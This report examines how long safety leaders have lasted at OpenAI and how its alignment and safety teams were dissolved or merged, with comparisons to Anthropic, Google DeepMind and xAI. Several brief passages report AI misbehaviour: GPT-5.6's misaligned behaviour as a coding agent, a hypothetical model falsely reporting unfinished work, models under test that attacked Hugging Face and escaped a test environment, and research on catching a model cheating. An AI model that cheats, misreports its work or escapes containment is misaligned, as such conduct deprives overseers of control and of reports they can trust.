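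None of this shows that OpenAI ignored Scandinaro's advice. No report describes a launch that he opposed, and in early August, after he had apparently left the post, the company slowed work on its next model because of that model's cyber capabilities. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made that decision. If OpenAI had moved Scandinaro to escape caution, it would probably not have slowed down a week or so later. But the decision also suggests that OpenAI could make an important safety decision without the post.

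The episode is better evidence of how little protection the post itself had. OpenAI advertised it at $555,000, and Altman warmly praised the new head. Within six months the company changed the arrangement without announcing it, and the public learned of the change from a newspaper about two weeks later. The next candidate would have good reason to ask for a fixed term or the right to report to the board before accepting.

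## OpenAI teams dissolved around their leaders' exits: superalignment, AGI readiness and mission alignment

Three OpenAI teams ended around the time they lost their leaders: superalignment in May 2024, AGI readiness in October 2024 and mission alignment in early 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness team, by contrast, continued after Madry and later Candela left it.

A leader's exit can end a team because teams at an AI lab compete for staff and computing power, and the leader usually argues for both. The remaining members may have nobody senior to speak for them, and some will look for other jobs. The company can search for a new leader or, more quickly, move the staff under existing managers. A company can also decide to close a team first, causing the leader to resign or take another job. In either case, the two events often happen in the same week, so outsiders can easily mistake cause for effect.

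| Leader | Post | From | To | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-lead, superalignment | 5 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 10 months on paper, under 5 in practice |
| Jan Leike | Co-lead, superalignment | 5 July 2023 | 16 May 2024 | 10 months |
| John Schulman | Scientific lead for alignment | May 2024 | August 2024 | about 3 months |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI readiness | unclear | October 2024 | unclear |
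| Joshua Achiam | Head of mission alignment | 25 September 2024 | early 2026 | about 16 months |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | February 2026 | 24 July 2026 | just over 5 months |

### Superalignment

OpenAI set up the superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years, by July 2027.

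OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company expected existing methods to fail because they rely partly on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system far cleverer than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to let it do much of the research. The team would use AI systems to help people assess other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model, and train some models to misbehave on purpose to check that its methods caught them.

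Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike. Leike was already head of alignment when OpenAI announced the team, so he held that title longer than the ten months in the table.

Sutskever stopped working on superalignment long before he left OpenAI. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire Altman. He soon said he regretted it, and he left the board when Altman returned. Some reports said he was still leading superalignment remotely after that, but *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who denied this. They said he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it after Thanksgiving. That effectively left Leike as the only leader for about six months.

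In the months before May 2024, OpenAI also dismissed two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, though it had moved Izmailov off the team before he left, according to Daily Maverick's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" shortly afterwards. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company. Leike wrote on X that his last day was 16 May, in a post reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company.

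In that sequence, the dissolution followed the exits. But in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said that it had started to merge the team's work into its research teams "weeks ago". If so, the merger was already under way when Leike resigned, and may have been one of his reasons. OpenAI had a motive for saying this, since a planned reorganisation looks better than one forced by two resignations. Izmailov's transfer fits the company's account but could have had other causes. OpenAI probably began to move some work before the resignations and made the final decision only when nobody was left to lead the team.

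### The promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Researchers need it to test their ideas on large models.

The promise was ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could mean 20 units in total over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 5 units a year, 20 units every year, or 1 or 2 a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

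All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

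The New Yorker later put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at 1 to 2 per cent, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of the magazine's investigation. It is unclear whether that is a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of a larger, later total.

OpenAI had technically not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, because more than three of the four years remained. A plan to spend most of the compute in the final year would have looked much like this at the start. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have told the team about any such plan.

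OpenAI could also count other teams' work towards its compute pledge. It had promised the compute for the problem of superintelligence alignment, and although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet", it expected many other teams to contribute. The senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024 asked whether the company would honour the commitment. At the start of August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This promise is easier to keep because a company-wide total could include work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer, and in 2023 OpenAI had described superalignment as an addition to that work. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it met either version.

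Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and they probably sympathised with the team. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

The dispute over compute is better evidence about the leaders' authority than how long either of them served. OpenAI had called their team vital and publicly promised it compute, but the leaders could not get what was promised because other executives controlled it. Sutskever's situation was unusual because he had just tried to remove Altman as chief executive and, according to the sources, was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt. A co-lead who had stayed out of the boardroom fight might have kept his influence and protected the team. But one source said the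 shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, even a co-founder on good terms with Altman could not get the team what OpenAI had promised.

### Alignment after Leike

When OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, it named John Schulman, another co-founder, as scientific lead for its alignment work. His team was reportedly taking over superalignment's responsibilities (Gizmodo, 2024). This gave the remaining researchers a senior leader who had not taken part in the attempt to fire Altman.

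Schulman left for Anthropic in August, after about three months in the job. Two co-founders and the former head of alignment had now given up responsibility for the same research in one summer. The superalignment team's closure doesn't fully explain Schulman's short term, since he knew about it when he took the job. But anyone who had relied on him to look after the work had to find another sponsor almost at once.

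It is unclear who immediately succeeded Schulman. Mia Glaese was head of alignment by July 2026, according to Gizmodo. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. OpenAI had apparently still not settled where this research belonged, more than two years after saying it would integrate it more deeply.

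### AGI readiness

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to Quartz, the AGI readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the world was for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, had worked at OpenAI for six years, first as a policy researcher and then as head of policy research. His final title was senior adviser for AGI readiness, but it is unclear when he received it.

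On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced his resignation and the end of the AGI readiness team. He could already tell colleagues where most of the team's work would go, so he and the company must have discussed closing it beforehand. The public record doesn't show whether he decided to leave before or after learning that the team would close.

The economic researchers, who had been part of the team until recently, were moving under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Fortune (2024) quoted Brundage as saying that other members would be "distributed among other teams". He was also arranging to hand some projects to Achiam, who was building the mission alignment team.

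Brundage described the parting as friendly and said he wanted more independence to do policy research. His team was easier to close than superalignment because it mostly gave advice, and much of the value of such a team depends on the adviser's experience and on executives' willingness to listen. OpenAI could have appointed another senior adviser, but a newcomer would have lacked Brundage's six years of working relationships. The closure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI rejected the team's advice, though it suggests the company saw no need for a permanent office to provide it.

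### Mission alignment

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. Murati and two senior researchers announced their departures the same day, so the team got little attention at first.

The mission alignment team seems to have had little to do with the research that Sutskever and Leike had led, despite its name. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described it as a support team that explained the company's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public. Data Phoenix added that the team was also supposed to check that internal operations were consistent with that mission. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) instead describes a team concerned with the company's AI models. Gizmodo thought the team seemed to be the successor to superalignment. OpenAI's description is more convincing,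 because the team had only six or seven people and the company had already given the technical research to Schulman. Whether Achiam counts as a safety executive depends on how much weight one gives to the team's job of checking the company's conduct.

In early 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team and moved the staff elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. The company attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving business. In a blog post on 11 February, Achiam said that in his new job as chief futurist he would study how the world changes in response to AI. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI, but it was unclear whether he would have a team.

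Achiam announced on 8 July that he was leaving and that his last day would be 24 July. The Taiwanese journalist 莊 reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* that Achiam gave no particular reason, saying only that he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and that the moment felt right. OpenAI had not named a new chief futurist at that point.

The dissolution happened about five months before Achiam left the company, so his exit cannot have caused it. Losing the team may have contributed to his decision to leave. A head who loses his team and is given a title with no known staff has less reason to stay, and a company can use such a title to ease someone out politely. But Achiam had joined as an intern in 2017 and might well have wanted a change after nine years. As chief futurist he had also worked with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on what regulation the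 company should support, so the job involved some substantive work.

He made no known public complaint about losing the team. He had been willing to argue about safety before. According to 莊, he testified in court that Elon Musk had called him a jackass during an argument about it. His public silence in 2026 is some evidence that he had no serious grievance, although people leaving a company often have other reasons to be tactful.

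### Whether the work continued

OpenAI has said it moved the work of these teams rather than stopping it. It told Bloomberg in 2024 that it was integrating the superalignment group more deeply across its research, and a spokesperson said in 2026 that the former members of mission alignment were doing similar work in other roles.

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across a company. Axios noted in 2024 that Google and Meta had also done this, and that all these companies argued that safety work should take place throughout the business. A researcher who sits with the people training a model can learn about a problem earlier and may persuade them to fix it. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a place in decisions. The superalignment team's experience only partly supports the critics, since it was a dedicated team and still could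 not get its compute.

Some alignment research continued. In December 2023 the superalignment team had published a study of whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. Two of the researchers on that study, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, were still at OpenAI in March 2025, when they published work on using one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it cheating. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 plan to use AI systems to help assess other AI systems. Madry also worked on the 2025 paper, which gives some support to OpenAI's assurance that he would keep doing safety work after leaving the Preparedness team.

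However, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu among the safety researchers who had gone. All three had worked on the December 2023 study, as had Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so seven of its twelve authors had left within nine months. Reassigning 25 people preserves their work only if they stay, and many of the most experienced people left.

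The aims of the research also seem to have changed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stressed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop" in their reply to Leike. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making more powerful future models safe. A researcher who moved to a product or model team under that policy might still work on safety every day, but not on the problem OpenAI had wanted to solve by 2027.

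The AGI readiness team's economic research had the best chance of surviving because it went to an executive whose main job was economics. The team's other work is harder to trace. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy questions such as how to test for dangerous capabilities, left soon after him. She told colleagues she could not see a place for herself to continue that kind of work at OpenAI. Her account contradicts the idea that everyone could continue their work elsewhere in the company, though it is only one person's experience.

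OpenAI did not disclose where it had moved the mission alignment team's members, so outsiders can't check whether their new jobs are similar to their old ones. Any projects still running that Brundage had handed to Achiam in 2024 lost their team for the second time in about 16 months.

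## OpenAI's head of safety systems and the merger of safety with research

OpenAI has kept its safety systems department since 2023, though it dissolved its superalignment, AGI readiness and mission alignment teams. According to Techyes, the department's original job was to deploy advanced models safely. Unlike planning how to control superintelligence, that work is hard to postpone, because OpenAI could hardly release a chatbot that nobody had trained to refuse dangerous requests.

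This may also be why the department has had no known period without a head. When Lilian Weng left, Johannes Heidecke took over, and Saachi Jain followed him. Both successors already worked at OpenAI.

| Person | Post | From | To | Time in post | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | unclear, but by July 2024 | November 2024 | at least 4 months | unclear |
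| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | late 2024 | July 2026 | about 20 months | unclear |
| Saachi Jain | Interim head of safety systems, later "head of safety" | July 2026 | probably still in post in late 2026 | unfinished | Mia Glaese |
| Mia Glaese | Vice president of research and safety | July 2026 | no known end | unfinished | probably Mark Chen |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | August 2025 | by mid-August 2026 | under a year | unclear |

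### Heidecke's term

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. Zeff (2026) reported for Wired, in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, that he became head of safety systems after Weng left. He is listed with that title in April 2025 on a government web page, Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025). If he took over at once, he held the post for about 20 months, which TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* rounds up to two years. His tenure was longer than that of any head of preparedness, and about four months longer than Achiam's at mission alignment.

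According to TNW, Heidecke worked on alignment, on rule-based rewards (a way of scoring a model's answers against written safety rules during training) and on tests for dangerous capabilities. The testing may explain how OpenAI could classify ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High in biological and chemical capability in 2025 without a head of preparedness, since the head of safety systems was probably supervising many of the tests.

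In the second week of July 2026, Heidecke told staff he was leaving. Zeff wrote that his departure "follows" the merger of safety with research, which gives the order of events but not the reason. The merger put Glaese above the head of safety systems, and senior managers often leave when they get a new boss. But Heidecke had been at OpenAI for five years and may have had other plans, in which case the company may have reorganised partly because it knew he was going. The choice of an interim successor suggests that the company had little time to prepare.

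Axios included Heidecke among the departures that an anonymous source attributed to underperformance, but it reported no criticism specific to him. Chen publicly thanked him for his contributions.

Heidecke made no known public complaint. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a Substack commentary by aidatumpoint, claims that OpenAI's departing safety leaders all said in some form that the company's structure did not match its mission. It quotes nothing from Heidecke to support this, and Achiam, whom it also mentions, gave no particular reason for leaving.

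### The chain of command after the merger

In the July 2026 merger, Chen put the safety teams under Glaese, who had been head of alignment until then. Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese.

Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint, an anonymous commentary. The source is weak, but the claim is plausible because Glaese is a research vice president and Chen, the chief research officer, wrote the memo announcing her new job. Chen presumably reports to Altman.

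The subject leaders for preparedness work report to Jain. If a biologist working under one of them thought a model was too dangerous to release, she would tell her subject leader, who would tell Jain. The concern would then go from Jain to Glaese, then to Chen, and then to Altman. Any of them could resolve the problem, or play it down before passing it on.

The most serious warnings can also go through the Safety Advisory Group, so a finding about biological weapons need not depend on Glaese's or Chen's agreement. The chain of command matters more for earlier decisions, such as whom to hire, how much compute a safety project gets and how long staff have to run a test. The superalignment team had lost out in decisions like these.

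How much the merger changed is hard to judge because it is unclear whom Heidecke reported to before it. If he reported to Chen, the safety teams were already part of research, and the merger only added one manager between the head of safety systems and the chief research officer. If he reported to Altman, the head of safety systems lost direct access to the person who makes the final decision on releases. Chen's power to rearrange Heidecke's teams is weak evidence that Heidecke reported to Chen.

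The merger was also part of a wider reorganisation that went beyond safety. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI confirmed in the same week that Greg Brockman would keep control of its products.

### The case for integration

Chen told staff that "we are training models at a much faster cadence", which had greatly shortened the time between releases. He said this left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He gave no figures, but the company's releases are consistent with a faster pace. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 eleven months later.

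A shorter development cycle leaves less time to fix problems found late. If OpenAI spends six months training and preparing a model, and safety staff find in the fifth month that it produces false reports about unfinished work, the company has time to retrain part of it. If the cycle lasts six weeks and they find the problem in the fifth week, the company must choose between delaying the release and hastily adding a filter that hides the symptom. Safety staff involved from the first week might have changed the training before the problem arose.

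A single manager can also settle disputes more quickly. Alignment researchers might want to fix the lying through further training, while safety systems staff might prefer a monitor that catches it. Glaese can now decide who does the work, whereas the groups' separate heads previously had to agree or take the matter to someone more senior.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week of Heidecke's announcement and said that the model showed concerning misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that this could happen when the model worked as a coding agent, according to aidatumpoint. Such faults support Chen's argument because they probably come from how a company trains its model, and a department that mainly blocks malicious users can do little about them.

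aidatumpoint treats the merger as OpenAI's response to the faults in GPT-5.6 and objects that the company should have slowed its releases instead. The first part is unlikely, because companies rarely plan such a reorganisation within days. The objection is fair, however. In the passages of the memo that Wired quoted, Chen took the pace of training as given and asked how safety staff could keep up with it.

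The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for early involvement. OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out, so a safety check just before release would have come too late. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff confine models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Once employees start using a model, the company tests its alignment and closely monitors what it does. Safety staff can do this work much more easily when working alongside the researchers.

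Brockman similarly defended the changes to preparedness work in August as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. He and Chen were defending their own decisions, so their statements explain what OpenAI intended but are weak evidence that the merger worked.

### The case for a separate check

A safety department sometimes has to delay researchers' work. If it reports to a research executive, it must ask permission from someone who may have promised that work by a certain date. TNW reported that critics think such a team has less leverage to delay or block a product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* similarly describes an independent safety team as a counterweight to the people whose job is to make models more capable. Internal auditors at large companies usually report to a committee of the board for much the same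 reason.

Glaese could be a strong defender of the safety teams, since she ran alignment before the merger and knows the technical problems. But she is also responsible for the research schedule, so if Jain asks for two more weeks of testing, she has to weigh the request against that schedule. The result depends a good deal on her judgement and on what Chen rewards, and a less sympathetic successor would have the same power over the safety teams.

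David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wrote in October that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He and Chen agreed that speed was putting pressure on safety work, but Robinson wanted more research before OpenAI built more capable systems. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to.

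The events of August partly support the spokesperson. When OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, it also moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and considered tighter limits on access, Tom's Guide reported. The safety teams had reported to Glaese for about a month by then, so the merger had not ruled out precautions that delay a model. It is unclear whether she or Jain had asked for them.

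In October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, as Forlini (2026) described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

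OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. But Korbak said the company had told him in person that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email, though it had given her access to that email for recruiting. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

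The three wrote in a joint letter on 8 October that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". If they are right, the remaining safety staff will be slower to report bad news, whoever their manager is. But a separate safety department might not have protected the three, because its staff would still have been OpenAI employees. Their case is a better argument for checks by people OpenAI cannot dismiss than for a separate department.

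The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end the work. On 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The programme has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Outside assessors could supply some of the independence that critics of the merger want, though in late 2026 it was too early to know how OpenAI would respond to a finding it disliked.

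Chen's reasons explain why safety staff should work with researchers from the start, but not why the head of safety systems should report to a research executive. OpenAI could have put safety staff on every research team and still had their head report to Altman, or given that person the right to go to the board. Glaese would have lost some of her power to settle disputes quickly, but OpenAI would have kept most of the benefits Chen described.

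### Jain's status

In July TNW wrote that OpenAI was searching for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. The original Wired report says only that Jain would be interim head, so TNW may have inferred the search from her title. Engadget's subheading said that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role, which would have made a search unnecessary, but the article itself describes Jain as the interim successor.

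OpenAI does not appear to have advertised for a permanent head of safety systems, though it may have searched privately. It had advertised the preparedness post only seven months earlier, and Altman had publicised that vacancy himself.

By 18 August OpenAI had dropped the word "interim" and was calling Jain "our head of safety". TNW and ETV Bharat received the same wording, so OpenAI had probably chosen it in advance. The company may have made Jain's appointment permanent without announcing it, or its press office may have shortened her title.

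According to Forlini, Korbak said in October that he had learned of his dismissal in a meeting with "OpenAI's head of safety", whom he did not name. He most likely meant Jain, since OpenAI had used the same title for her in August, but he could have meant Glaese.

Jain therefore probably still led the department in late 2026, with a larger job than her July title suggested. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent appointment or named anyone else.

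### The alignment teams and the head of ethics

Glaese's new title no longer mentions alignment, and it is unclear whether she still leads that work directly or handed it to someone else. In August, Axios noted the messy reorganisation of the alignment teams, which came about a month after Chen had given coordination as a reason for the merger.

Reorganisations usually make coordination worse before they improve it, so this doesn't show that Chen was wrong. But the timing was unfortunate, because OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had escaped a test environment while the teams best placed to explain it were changing managers. CTech reports that a source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball", though the remark seems to be about the company as a whole. It is not publicly known how the alignment teams ended up or who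 leads them.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left during the same upheaval. She had taken the post in August 2025, CTech reported, and the Financial Times revealed her departure about a year later. Tom's Guide reported that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist, so she may have had no team to lead, and it is debatable whether she counts as a safety executive.

Apart from the timing, little connects Bakalar's exit with the merger. The accounts of the merger don't mention her post, and she does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving. Tom's Guide cautioned against assuming that the people who left OpenAI's safety work that summer did so for the same reason.

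## Time in post at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's safety heads have had short terms, from about three months for Schulman in alignment to about 20 months for Heidecke in safety systems. If rival labs keep theirs much longer, the cause is probably OpenAI and not this kind of job. Anthropic is the closest comparison. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety and founded the company with them in 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

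| Person | Post at Anthropic | From | To | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam McCandlish | Responsible Scaling Officer | autumn 2023 | 15 October 2024 | 13 months at most |
| Jared Kaplan | Responsible Scaling Officer | 15 October 2024 | no known end | just over 2 years, if he still holds it |
| Jan Leike | Lead or co-lead, alignment science | mid-2024 | no known end | at least 17 months |
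| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment stress-testing | early 2024 | unclear | probably at least 18 months |
| Evan Hubinger | Lead, alignment science | by September 2026 | no known end | unfinished |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research | early 2025 | February 2026 | about 1 year |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, took the job. In October 2024 he handed it to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer.

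Anthropic announced the change near the end of *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), saying that McCandlish had overseen the policy's first implementation and would now concentrate on being chief technology officer. This explanation is believable because the responsible scaling officer's job was growing. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists expanded duties for the role in the new version, which came out the same day.

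In the announcement, Anthropic also admitted that it had fallen short of the policy a few times in the policy's first year. It had finished one set of model tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and did not connect them with the change of officer. They look too minor to have led to a founder losing the post, though Anthropic was assessing its own conduct.

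Kaplan probably still held the post in late 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of the policy up to May 2026, with notes on the changes, and none of the notes mentions a new officer. They also omit the handover from McCandlish to Kaplan, though, so they could have omitted a later change too. Kaplan was still at the company when it filed to go public, and Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* gives his title then as chief science officer.

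These terms are hard to compare with those of OpenAI's heads of preparedness, because McCandlish and Kaplan, both founders, each had another demanding job at the same time. When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was also advertising for a "Head of Responsible Scaling" to coordinate the many teams that had to comply with the policy. A separate group, the Frontier Red Team, worked out how models might cause harm and tested what they could do, much as OpenAI's Preparedness team did. The people in charge of that daily work are closer counterparts to Madry and Scandinaro than McCandlish and Kaplan are. Any turnover in the head of responsible scaling job would not show up in the officers' terms.

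### What founders bring to the post

A founder is harder to push aside than a hired manager. Anthropic's share filing gives its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of some directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. An independent trust, however, chooses the majority of the board. Kaplan owns about 242.4 million shares, slightly more than Amodei, and would still be one of the company's largest individual shareholders if Amodei removed him from the officer's post after an argument about a model. OpenAI, by contrast, advertised its preparedness post as employment it could end at any time.

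A founder also has more to lose from caution. KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so a delay that hurt the share price could cost Kaplan a lot of money. A catastrophe would cost him money too, but investors would certainly see a delay and might not see the disaster it prevented.

Kaplan's other job creates a second conflict. As chief science officer, he oversees the development of Anthropic's foundation models, according to Observer's 2025 profile, so he has to judge the risks of work he helps to direct. Critics of OpenAI's merger of safety with research made much the same complaint about putting the safety teams under Glaese. McCandlish was in a similar position as chief technology officer. A research or technology executive has therefore been responsible for Anthropic's main safety policy from the beginning, and the company's record includes no officer whose only job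 was safety.

Employees may also hesitate to accuse a founder of breaking the rules. The policy partly addresses this by letting staff report a suspected breach to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and by requiring that any report about the officer's own conduct also go to a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation.

The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", who need not be a founder. A later officer could take over Kaplan's duties without having his shares or his long relationship with Amodei. KSL reported that once most of the founders have left, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, but the description of the officer's job doesn't set a term.

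Anthropic's founders have so far tended to change jobs within the company rather than leave. All seven were still there in April 2026, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). McCandlish had become chief architect by the time Rahul Patil, an executive from the payments company Stripe, took over as chief technology officer in October 2025. Jack Clark moved from head of policy to head of public benefit.

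Some safety work seems to move with Anthropic's co-founders when they change roles. Ben Mann, one of the co-founders, worked on alignment and on reducing harm as lead product engineer. Since January 2026 he has jointly run Anthropic Labs, a unit for experimental products. Observer reported that he and his co-lead, Mike Krieger, oversee the restricted release of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses. A list of safety heads based on job titles would omit Mann, even though he helps manage one of the company's most sensitive models.

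### Anthropic's alignment and safeguards leads

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in late May 2024, less than two weeks after his last day at OpenAI. Observer listed him as Alignment Science Lead in November 2025, so he had been at Anthropic for at least 17 months, compared with ten months in his superalignment post at OpenAI.

The contrast makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because Leike had led alignment at OpenAI before the superalignment team existed. Still, he complained about resources when he left OpenAI and has made no known complaint about them at Anthropic.

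By September 2026 Evan Hubinger had the same title. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* calls him Alignment Science Lead, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he leads alignment science. Hubinger may have succeeded Leike, or the two may share the job, since Leike has described himself as co-leading the team. If Leike was still in post that September, he had served about 27 months, longer than any OpenAI safety head whose term has a known length. If Hubinger replaced him soon after Observer's profile appeared, Leike served closer to 18 months.

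Hubinger already worked in the department when he announced, in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* in early 2024, that he had started to lead a new team. Its first members were Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid, and its task was to attack Anthropic's alignment methods and tests and show by experiment how they could fail. Hubinger's profile on a discussion site listed him as head of the team and included work from as late as July 2025. If he had kept the profile up to date, he led the team for about a year and a half.

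Anthropic promoted Hubinger from finding fault with its alignment research to helping lead it, which suggests that his criticism did not harm his career. However, according to Anthropic's 2024 announcement, the stress-testing programme was part of the Alignment Science team. Hubinger was therefore probably testing the work of his own department, and his successor as head of stress-testing may now have to criticise him.

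Hubinger has continued to criticise Anthropic in public. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the early training of models, resigned in September 2026 and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, and he did not say that anyone had overruled him or denied him resources. His remark is a warning about the state of the research and only weak evidence about how much authority his post carries.

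Mrinank Sharma had a shorter term. He led safeguards research, which studies ways to stop people misusing the models, for about a year before resigning in February 2026. He had been at Anthropic for two years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, and wrote in a public letter that he wanted work closer to his values. Anthropic has lost at least one safety head about as quickly as OpenAI usually loses its own.

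### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind set up an AI safety and alignment organisation in early 2024 under Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Rohin Shah led its team for the risks of artificial general intelligence, with Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, as the team's executive sponsor. As at Anthropic, a founder backed the work while other people ran it day to day. By the spring of 2025, Dragan was still in her role and had led safety for more than a year, longer than anyone has led preparedness at OpenAI.

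Vincent Stark, xAI's head of product safety, and Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety in the later stages of training, announced around January 2026 that they were leaving. The company was then facing public anger over sexualised images of real people that users had made with its chatbot, Grok, but the timing doesn't establish why either of them left.

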